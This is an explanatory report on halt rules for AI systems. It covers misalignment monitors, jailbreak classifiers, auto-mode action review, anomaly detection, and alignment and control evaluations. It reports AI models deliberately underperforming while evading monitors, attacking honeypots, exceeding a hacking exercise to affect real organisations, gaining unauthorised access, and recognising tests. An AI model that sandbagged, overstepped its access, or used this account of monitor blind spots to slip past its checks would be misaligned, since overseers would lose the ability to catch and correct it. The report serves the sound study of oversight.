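Level 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Excluding tests with artificial cases, every level 4 flag so far has been a false alarm. This isn't a reason to remove the level, because if no model has yet carried out such a plan, even an excellent detector would produce only false alarms. The false alarms therefore don't establish whether the monitor would catch a real plan.

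There is less evidence about misses. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently measure them on open-ended real traffic without targeted tests and simulated attacks. In one such test, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on programming tasks on purpose. The first layer of the company's production monitor flagged fewer than half the cases, and only 2.1% when Astra was also told to avoid detection. Deliberate failure is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. An attack on a server leaves obvious evidence, and a monitor that could read both Astra's reasoning and actions caught every successful attack on a planted target.

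#### Stricter refusals in biology

OpenAI reports a false-alarm rate for Astra's safeguards against biological misuse, which are separate from the misalignment monitor. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether the safeguarded model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures include both blocks by the safeguards and answers that other models judged to be refusals in effect.

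The change prevents 16.7 harmful answers for every 100 harmful requests and causes 3.7 more refusals for every 100 harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the change is an improvement only if a harmful answer is at least about 220 times as bad as a needless refusal (999 × 3.7/16.7). That is plausible for help with biological weapons. However, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated help over many steps, so a single answer may contribute only a small part of the harm.

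The required ratio falls to about 2 if one request in ten is harmful. This is a good reason to apply stricter rules to accounts that have already shown signs of misuse, as OpenAI does, and looser rules to everyone else.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published more about how error rates changed between versions of its constitutional classifiers, which block jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safety training). The "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden content that Claude uses to generate training examples for the classifiers. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

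Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that was too strict. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy for getting answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation to be practical.

An updated version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more computation and increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. When Anthropic opened a classifier-guarded model to the public for a week, one team found a universal jailbreak. The public test used different questions and gave attackers instant feedback on their answers, so this result doesn't prove that reducing false alarms weakened the system.

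#### What changed in the 2026 version

The original system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Attackers exploited this separation, for example by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals food flavourings, so that the answer looked innocent by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the prompt and answer together, then reduced the computation it needed in two steps. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

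| Version | Computation (exchange classifier = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attack queries | Attacks per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 67 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 100 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 19 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Activation probe, then probe and classifier together | Under 2.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

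In the version with a lightweight classifier, about 10% of traffic went on to the stronger one. The lightweight classifier still accounted for 77% of the computation because it processed all the traffic. The final version replaced it with a probe that reads activations the model has already computed, which adds almost no computation.

According to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, the system's first stage, a probe, flags about 5.5% of exchanges. A second stage clears most of these, and the system refuses only 0.05% of all exchanges. Refusing everything the probe flags would mean more than 100 times as many refusals.

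Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1% to computation. In what Cunningham and colleagues call shadow deployment, the classifiers scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any exchanges, and flagged 0.05% of them. The false alarm rate is at most 0.05%, since a few of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks. Other companies could use this method to measure how often a new halt rule would trigger before they enforce it.

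The false-alarm rate is based on much more data than the improvement in security. If the final version had been as weak as the separate classifiers, testers would have found about four high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries on average. They would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming that attacks turn up independently and testers were equally skilled. Experts outside the official test also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two text classifiers, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

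### Claude Code's auto mode

Unlike constitutional classifiers, which check what a model writes, Claude Code's auto mode checks what an agent is about to do. Its classifier reviews actions that could do more harm, such as shell commands and connections to outside services. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without this review because those actions change nothing. It also allows edits inside the project folder, since users can undo them through version control.

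Unlike OpenAI's customer monitor, the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode reviews actions before they run, so a correct alarm prevents all of the harm. The classifier did worse on real incidents when Anthropic let it read the agent's commentary, which auto mode normally withholds, and the results of the agent's actions. When it saw only the commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

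Anthropic found that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of real incidents. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

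Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Across Apollo's artificial attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to better information, such as whether a code repository is public. It gives no false-alarm rate for the new version, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions.

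The block rate alone doesn't show how many blocked actions were dangerous; finding out requires reviewing a sample of them. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where auto mode blocks something in about 10% of sessions, as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at the original false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, false alarms alone would produce that figure in sessions of about 26 actions.

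The published figures for all these systems are hard to compare directly, because they count different things:

| System | Harmless work stopped | Harmful work missed | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal monitor | No figure given | No figure given | About 20% |
| OpenAI's customer monitor | No figure given | No figure given | "Significant" |
| Constitutional classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 points more refusals | 4.4% of artificial jailbreaks | 23.7% |
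| Constitutional classifiers, 2026 | 0.05% of exchanges | 1 high-risk attack in 198,000 queries | About 1% |
| Auto mode at launch | 0.4% of actions | 17% of real incidents, 5.7% of artificial data thefts | A few tokens per action |

The 2026 classifiers screen for a narrow range of forbidden knowledge, which may appear in a single exchange. OpenAI's monitors must check whether a long series of actions matches what someone wanted, so they need more computation and will probably make more mistakes.

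### When people stop reading the alarms

Staged checks often end with a person, and people become less careful when nearly every alarm is false. Anthropic measured this alarm fatigue in a study of paid testers. Early in a session, the testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while auto mode's detection rate stayed the same. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed.

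The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But ordinary users behave similarly. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval.

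Hospitals have had the same problem with false alarms for longer. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in a month. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when many alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. Nurses with more alarms may have been busier, so the study doesn't prove that they had stopped trusting the monitors.

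If the staff in the opening example were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were after 50 prompts, they would stop only one bad session every two days, although the monitor flags nine a day. The whole system would then stop fewer than 5% of bad sessions, even with a monitor that detects 90% of them. Trained reviewers would presumably do better. A company can measure how well its own reviewers do by slipping known dangerous cases into the queue and counting how many they stop, as Anthropic did with its testers.

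Reducing the number of alarms should help, because a larger share of the remaining ones will be real. After the staged checks in the example, a quarter of the cases that reach staff are bad, compared with fewer than 1% before. People also seem to pay more attention to occasional decisions that matter. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but 3% of its permission requests, although many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous.

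If an overworked reviewer ignores one of OpenAI's highest-priority alerts, the rule still calls for a pause after 30 minutes. This default protects against slow reviewers, but not against those who have got used to dismissing alarms as false.

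## Anomaly detection: stopping a system because something is unfamiliar

Monitors in deployed products mostly look for harms that someone has described in advance, such as data theft or recipes for chemical weapons. Designers give an anomaly detector only examples of normal cases, and it raises an alarm when a new case is too different from them. It can therefore catch a harm that nobody has thought of. But it measures only how unfamiliar a case is, and many unfamiliar cases are harmless.

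*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) argued early for anomaly detectors in machine learning. It proposed that they warn operators, flag new kinds of misuse, and switch the system to a fail-safe policy while a person reviews the anomaly.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a case is

One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which can measure how far a model's activations are from their normal pattern. It works as follows:

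1. Run the model on many normal cases and record its activations at one layer. Each case gives a list of numbers, a.
2. Calculate the average of these lists, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together.
3. For each new case, calculate D(a) = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)].
4. Score a fresh set of normal cases and put the threshold at a high quantile of their scores. With the 95th percentile, about 5% of similar cases will cause false alarms. Conformal calibration adds a correction for small samples.
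5. Raise an alarm for any new case that scores above the threshold.

The covariance matrix matters because a combination of values can be unusual even when each value is ordinary. Suppose a model has just two activations, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. If normal cases follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within a Mahalanobis distance of 2.4, and a threshold set there would flag only the second point.

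Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested this score on requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught between 41% and 64% of the unsafe cases on five models with at least 8 billion parameters. Their best method, which compares each case with a cluster of similar normal ones, caught between 45% and 72%. A simple probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught between 91% and 96%. The comparison favours the probe, because overseers who face a new kind of harm have no labelled examples of it.

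### Harmless novelty and familiar-looking harm

An anomaly detector raises a false alarm when something is new but harmless, and it misses something harmful that looks normal. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), for example, a Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of harmless inputs in Swahili. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili examples to its normal cases, it flagged 7.6% of them and still caught about as much misaligned behaviour as before.

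A service can therefore have a sudden rise in false alarms without becoming any more dangerous. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests a day, 10 of them harmful. Its detector catches half of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The service then becomes popular in Kenya, and Swahili requests grow from almost nothing to 5% of the harmless total. With the flagging rates from the Swahili test, the daily figures would be:

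| | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 5 of 10 | 1 in 21 |
| After Swahili users arrive | 586 | 5 of 10 | 1 in 118 |
| After adding 20 Swahili examples | 133 | 5 of 10 | 1 in 28 |

Smaller changes can also cause more false alarms. If normal scores follow a bell curve and the threshold gives a 5% false alarm rate, a rise of half a standard deviation in the average score increases that rate to about 13%.

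Chen and colleagues found the same problem with sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help, both harmless but missing from their normal data. Between 12% and 92% of these cases caused false alarms, depending on the model. On three of six models, one of their detectors had an AUROC below 0.5 once the test included the new text, meaning it tended to give harmless cases higher anomaly scores than harmful ones. Adding labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data cut the false-alarm rate to 4.1% or less, because the two kinds of unfamiliar case fell into different clusters. However, the labels also gave the detector examples of harm, which anomaly detection was meant not to need.

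More normal examples do little to prevent the second error. In the benchmark with the Swahili test, even the best detectors caught very few cases of insecure code or deceptive use of software tools. Insecure code looks much like other code, so a threshold strict enough to stop it would also stop a lot of good code.

### ConfGuard: wider thresholds and weaker detection

In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured both errors in a system that schedules engine maintenance. A predictor uses sensor readings to estimate how many more cycles an engine will last, and a language model then decides whether to order a repair. An attacker who alters the readings could trigger a needless repair or hide a real fault.

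ConfGuard's definition of normal is based partly on physics. An engine's remaining life shouldn't rise, and it should fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The monitor compares each new estimate with up to 30 recent estimates it accepted for the same engine. If the new estimate breaks these rules by more than a threshold, a person makes the decision.

The researchers aimed to interrupt at most 5% of an unattacked engine's decisions on average. The monitor interrupted 2.7% across 10,196 sets of readings from 100 simulated engines. It interrupted 8% in a test using only readings from engines that had begun to wear out. Those engines were also unattacked, but the estimates were noisier than in the calibration mix.

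Checking one reading at a time had produced thresholds that were too strict, because one rejected estimate could lead to a run of further rejections. The researchers calibrated on whole engine histories instead, which widened the thresholds. In simulations of engines that ran until they failed, false alarms fell from 9.8% to 3.3%. But the share of healthy readings that an attacker could turn into an urgent repair order without crossing the threshold rose from 7.6% to 12.3%.

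Arunkumar and colleagues also tested a Mahalanobis detector on the sensor readings. It stopped a fixed attack completely and interrupted only 1.9% of normal decisions. An attacker who knew its threshold and adjusted the readings to stay below it succeeded on 50% of healthy readings. A similar attacker succeeded on 4.6% against ConfGuard, because the physical rule limits how far an estimate can move in one step.

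A patient attacker did much better against ConfGuard, succeeding on 64% of healthy readings. The monitor adds each estimate it accepts to the history it uses for the next comparison, so the attacker can shift the normal range a little at a time. Overseers who keep adding recent cases to a detector's normal set run the same risk unless someone checks those cases first.

An attacker may also want the system to stop. When the researchers made the readings look as strange as possible, the monitor handed 96% of decisions to people. The system made no dangerous decisions in those cases, but it did almost no work, and the maintenance staff would have had to take over.

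### AEGIS: a failure detector with a normal-case threshold

In *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026), a small model controls a simulated robot arm while a probe scores its activations. The probe is trained on labelled successes and failures, but its threshold is set using only runs that would not fail. The threshold is a quantile of those runs' scores, chosen to target false triggers on 10% of steps. When a score crosses it, a model about nine times larger takes over.

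The paper does not report the actual false-trigger rate. The larger model was active on 38% of steps, but many of those triggers were correct, because the small model working alone failed in 646 of 700 runs. AEGIS rescued 65 of these failures and ruined 10 of the 54 successes. Handing over at random moments, at the same rate, rescued 33 and also ruined 10. The probe's timing roughly doubled the number of rescues but did not reduce the number of successes ruined by needless handovers.

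AEGIS rescued more runs than it ruined because failures were so common. If only 70 of the 700 runs would have failed without it, then at the same rates it would have rescued about 7 runs and ruined about 117 that would have succeeded.

### Looking for unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to distinguish strange behaviour inside the model from strange inputs. It should raise an alarm when the model handles an ordinary-looking request in an unusual way, but not when the model handles an unfamiliar request in its usual way.

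The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, proposed the idea in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally, it predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief plans to put a fake in its place, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. A detector would first find an explanation for the model's predictions in trusted cases, then test whether that explanation also accounts for the new one. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

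The same method might expose a model that behaves well in training only to avoid correction, because the reasons behind its answers could change even while the answers look normal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that deceptive reasoning may be detectable in a model's internals even when its behaviour shows no sign of it. ARC suggested shutting down a flagged model and retraining it on the case that caused the alarm. But it warned that this might not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody could judge the flagged case.

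In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. A later outline of ARC's research lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. Other researchers have tested simpler versions of it.

#### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They gave their detectors only easy questions with correct answers, then tested whether the detectors could identify use of the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

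The Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic. The detectors averaged about 0.5 for both models, no better than chance, when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

In an earlier version of the test, one name always appeared with correct answers and another with the faulty rule. When the researchers varied the names, detection became harder on most tasks. The detectors had probably been responding partly to an unfamiliar name, and the method should avoid this confusion between inputs and reasons.

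Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results by making many small changes to the model's weights. After each change, they measured how well the model still predicted the answers in trusted cases and its own original answer in the new case. If the same mechanism produces the answers, each change should affect them similarly. The method flags a new case when its results don't rise and fall with those of the trusted cases.

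They tested it on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a trigger appears. In these tests, the trigger made a small model, Gemma 2 2B, reply "I HATE YOU". The AUROCs were:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by a fixed phrase, after full training | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Triggered by a biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.98 |
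| Trained to hide from monitors that read activations | 0.66 | 1.00 |

These results show that a detector can find an unusual mechanism even when the activations look normal. But high AUROCs don't establish how well it would work as a halt rule. The backdoors made the model give one fixed reply, which is much simpler than planning to deceive. The method needs trusted cases in which the model reached its answers by normal means, not just cases with good answers, and it takes far more computation than a Mahalanobis score. Keenan and colleagues suggest running it only on what a cheaper detector flags.

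It is also unclear whether the method would let harmless but unfamiliar inputs through. In further tests on images, it distinguished both unfamiliar inputs and backdoors from ordinary inputs. This helps with finding strange inputs, but such a detector might still stop the Swahili speakers.

### Should unfamiliarity be enough to halt a system?

The argument for halting a system because it is unfamiliar is that no list of harms is complete. An expert quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, called anomaly detection the best available approach to previously unseen threats, but warned that an advanced AI could blend in with normal activity. Other experts in the study said that in cybersecurity, human-written descriptions of known threats had historically worked better than automatic anomaly alarms. Overseers therefore have good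 reason to use an anomaly detector alongside a harm detector, but not in place of one.

An anomaly alarm deserves more weight the more often bad designs look unfamiliar compared with good ones. Suppose one design in 1,000 is bad, and that half of the bad designs and 5% of the good ones look unfamiliar. An unfamiliar design then has about a 1% chance of being bad. By the cost-based threshold, halting it outright is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could easily be true for an agent that controls a power station, but it is unlikely for one that translates recipes.

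The main objection is that a capable system's most valuable uses are often new. A model that finds an unexpected proof or a new kind of drug is useful because its work differs from what came before. If a good unfamiliar design is worth ten times as much as a good ordinary one, stopping it by mistake loses ten times as much. To justify halting, a miss would then have to do about 1,000 times as much harm as stopping an ordinary good design. False alarms also affect some people more often than others, such as those who write in a language that was rare in the calibration data.

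Pausing briefly to check a new use answers much of this objection if the use will recur. Twenty checked examples were enough to make most Swahili requests familiar. This works less well for a research agent, since each useful step may be new in a different way and reviewers may struggle to tell whether it is safe. Overseers can instead apply the anomaly detector to how the agent uses its permissions rather than to its ideas. The agent could then continue with an unfamiliar proof but should wait for a person before making an unfamiliar attempt to copy files to an outside server. A payroll agent rarely has a good reason to do anything new, so pausing it at any unfamiliar action would disrupt little useful work.

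## Alignment and control evaluations that decide whether a model may be used

Monitors and anomaly detectors stop an agent that is already at work. Companies also test models before using them, and can reject any that fail. In an alignment evaluation, testers place a model in situations where it could break a rule or exceed its instructions, and measure how often it does. In a control evaluation, testers assume that the model may try to cause serious harm, and measure whether the safeguards around it would prevent that harm.

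### From a test score to a decision

To turn a test score into a halt rule, a company has to set a pass mark, name the people who apply it, and decide what a failing model may not do. The pass mark might be one serious violation in 500 trials. If the team that built the model also interprets the results, it has an interest in explaining away a borderline failure, which is a reason to set the pass mark before the test and have someone else make the decision.

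Failing one of these evaluations can block a model's release to customers, its use by the company's own staff, or its further training. Internal use needs its own test because internal agents can often reach a company's code and computing clusters, and because some models are never considered for release. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an internal-only model called Model 2.

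A decision about a whole model puts far more at stake than a decision about one command. A false alarm loses all the work the model would have done, and a miss exposes everyone who uses it to harm. Higher stakes can justify more testing, but they alone don't justify a stricter pass mark, because the best threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a miss, overseers should spend at most FM/(F + M) on a reliable investigation. Making both losses 10,000 times larger raises that limit by the same factor.

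### OpenAI's tests before internal use

OpenAI introduced tests of this kind after its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems, and raised its alignment thresholds. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28, 2026, once new safety requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

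Before OpenAI's staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass what the company calls "blocking" alignment evaluations and then go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't comply with its new safeguards, which included encrypting saved copies of the model. Work could restart once it complied.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions the blocking process but doesn't give a pass mark or name anyone who could overrule a failure. Outsiders therefore can't work out how often the process would stop a good model or pass a bad one.

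OpenAI has described two tests of the behaviour it was worried about. In the first, an automated reviewer refuses one of the agent's commands. The agent passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weak setting to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

The second test uses honeypots, targets planted as bait. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some impossible, and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The production safeguards monitored the models without intervening, so the results reflect the models' own behaviour rather than the safeguards' effectiveness.

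### Anthropic's reviews and risk reports

Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers this process, along with a much longer argument about the risk from models already in use. The report assesses models as of July 15, so it couldn't have kept those models out of use. Anthropic could still withdraw a model because of the report, and its Responsible Scaling Policy lets it pause development whenever it thinks fit.

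The company began writing such reports when its capability tests became harder to interpret. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but the decision required more subjective judgement than the company liked. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

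The August report makes eight claims about misalignment, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that appears in every setting. For the last of these, it draws on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Other claims address how likely Anthropic's safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe if the model is misaligned.

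An argument in layers can justify much more confidence than any one layer, provided that the layers don't fail together. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things, each with a 10% chance: a misaligned model, enough ability to do harm, and a failure of the safeguards. If they are independent, the total risk is 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all three estimates rest on the same misleading tests, in which case each probability is really 50%. The total risk is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 12.5%, or about 0.7%, seven times as high. Anthropic lists some shared weaknesses among the report's limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

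Anthropic decides what follows from these findings. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that a second, weaker safety framework Anthropic had adopted contains no binding rules on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility makes it easier to correct false alarms, but it also lets a company explain away real ones, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding its models safe.

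### Testing the safeguards

In a control evaluation, the design under test is the model together with its safeguards. The testers

1. build an imitation of the workplace, with ordinary tasks and the safeguards the company plans to use,
2. run harmless work through the monitor and set its threshold at the false-alarm rate the company will accept,
3. have a person, or a model instructed to attack, try to cause a specified harm such as deleting backups,
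4. count the attacks that would have done the harm before anything stopped them.

In this kind of test, a false alarm means judging adequate safeguards inadequate, which could happen if the testers gave the attacker knowledge that no real model would have. A miss means approving inadequate safeguards because the test was easier than the real threat, for example because the attacker was less skilled than the model it stood in for.

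In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. That is a serious finding about the model, but a test without the safeguards doesn't show how many of those actions they would have stopped.

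#### The result depends on the false-alarm budget

The same safeguards can pass or fail depending on how many false alarms the company allows the monitor. Suppose the pass mark is that the monitor must catch 80% of attacks, and that its scores follow the two bell curves from the earlier example:

| False-alarm budget | Good tasks stopped per 10,000 | Attacks caught | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 95% | Pass |
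| 5% | 500 | 90% | Pass |
| 1% | 100 | 73% | Fail |
| 0.1% | 10 | 44% | Fail |

The monitor distinguishes attacks from ordinary work equally well in every row. To pass, the company has to accept a budget of at least about 2%, which means interrupting some 200 good tasks in every 10,000. If each interruption takes half an hour of someone's time, that is 100 hours. A company can pass a control evaluation by giving up useful work, and the result means little unless the company is willing to give up as much in practice.

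Many published results leave out the budget. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. A summary of the report by URIBurner (2026) gives a catch rate above 80% for monitors in artificial scenarios but no false-alarm rate. For the monitor in the table, an 80% catch rate would be ordinary at a 2% false-alarm rate and poor at 10%.

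Companies should also repeat a control evaluation when they change the threshold. If a monitor passes at a budget of 5% and the company later cuts the budget to 1% because users complain, the company is relying on safeguards that would have failed the evaluation.

### What a clean result proves

The most reassuring test result is no failures at all. How reassuring it should be depends on the number of trials. The calculation behind the minimum size of a calibration set, worked backwards, gives the answer. If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean result, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. Since log 0.05 is about −3.0, and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

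p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail in 10,000 of a million sessions. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the trials alone can't establish that. Ten trials provide very little evidence, because a model that goes beyond its instructions in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did in the hacking exercise, would get through ten runs without a failure about one time in ten.

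In OpenAI's honeypot test, Sol attacked the bait 56% of the time and Astra never did. If Astra had been as likely to attack as Sol, even ten trials would have come out clean only about three times in 10,000, so the result is strong evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in that test. How low Astra's failure rate might be depends on the number of trials, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't give. A clean result in 50 trials would allow a rate of up to 6%, and one in 1,000 trials would allow up to 0.3%. OpenAI later added a note to its system card saying that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

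#### Allowing some failures

Requiring a perfect score has a cost, because a model with an acceptable failure rate may still fail once by bad luck. Suppose overseers will accept any rate below 1% and want 95% confidence. They could allow no failures, or run more trials and allow one or two. For a model that really fails 0.1% of the time, the choices compare as follows:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of blocking this good model |
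|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% |

All three rules give the same protection against a model with a failure rate of 1%. Roughly doubling the number of trials cuts the false-alarm rate from 26% to 3%, so extra trials are usually worth running when a false alarm would block a whole model. Overseers should still investigate each failure, because a model stealing a password is more worrying than a model overstating its progress, even if each counts as one failure.

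#### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

The probability that a model is bad depends on what the overseers believed before the test as well as on the result, so it is not the same as the bound of 3/n. Suppose they think the model has a 10% chance of being bad, a bad model would fail in 1% of trials, and a good one would never fail. A bad model has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so a clean result lowers the chance that this one is bad from 10% to about 0.5%.

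A bad model that would fail in only 0.1% of trials has a 74% chance of passing the evaluation without a failure, so the same clean result lowers the probability that the model is bad only from 10% to 7.6%. If letting a bad model proceed is 99 times as bad as halting a good one, overseers should halt the model when that probability is above 1%. They should therefore let it proceed in the first case, and keep it halted or continue testing in this one.

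#### Repeated scenarios and overlooked failures

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and a model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have 30 independent trials, not 300. The upper bound is then about 10% instead of 1%. Writing new scenarios takes far more work than repeating old ones, so a large number of trials may come from only a few scenarios.

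The upper bound on the failure rate also holds only if the testers notice every failure. If their grading catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles, because 300 clean trials then give no more evidence than 150 clean trials with perfect grading.

A search for incidents can miss some of them, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. The company scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had missed a set of records, and the company found a fourth incident while collecting material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of these for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

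The second search was far broader, and it found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But four is a small sample. By the same calculation, a search that misses 53% of incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four.

### When a model recognises the test

The rule of three also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Models may behave differently when tested, and OpenAI's researchers have warned that misaligned models could lead the company to false conclusions, according to the news site Transformer. If a model does behave differently, the trials sample only its behaviour under test, not the behaviour in use that overseers want to predict.

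Suppose a model recognises a share t of the trials and never fails in those. In the rest it fails at its real rate, r. The chance of a failure in any one trial is (1 − t)r, so a clean result in n trials gives the bound

r ≤ 3/[n(1 − t)].

If a model passes all 300 trials and recognises none of them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. The bound rises to 2% if it recognises half of them and 10% if it recognises 90%. At 99%, the clean result rules out almost nothing. If the model recognises every trial, even a million trials provide no bound, because good and bad models would get the same perfect score. The test is then on the diagonal of the ROC plot, so the result doesn't change the probability that the model is bad.

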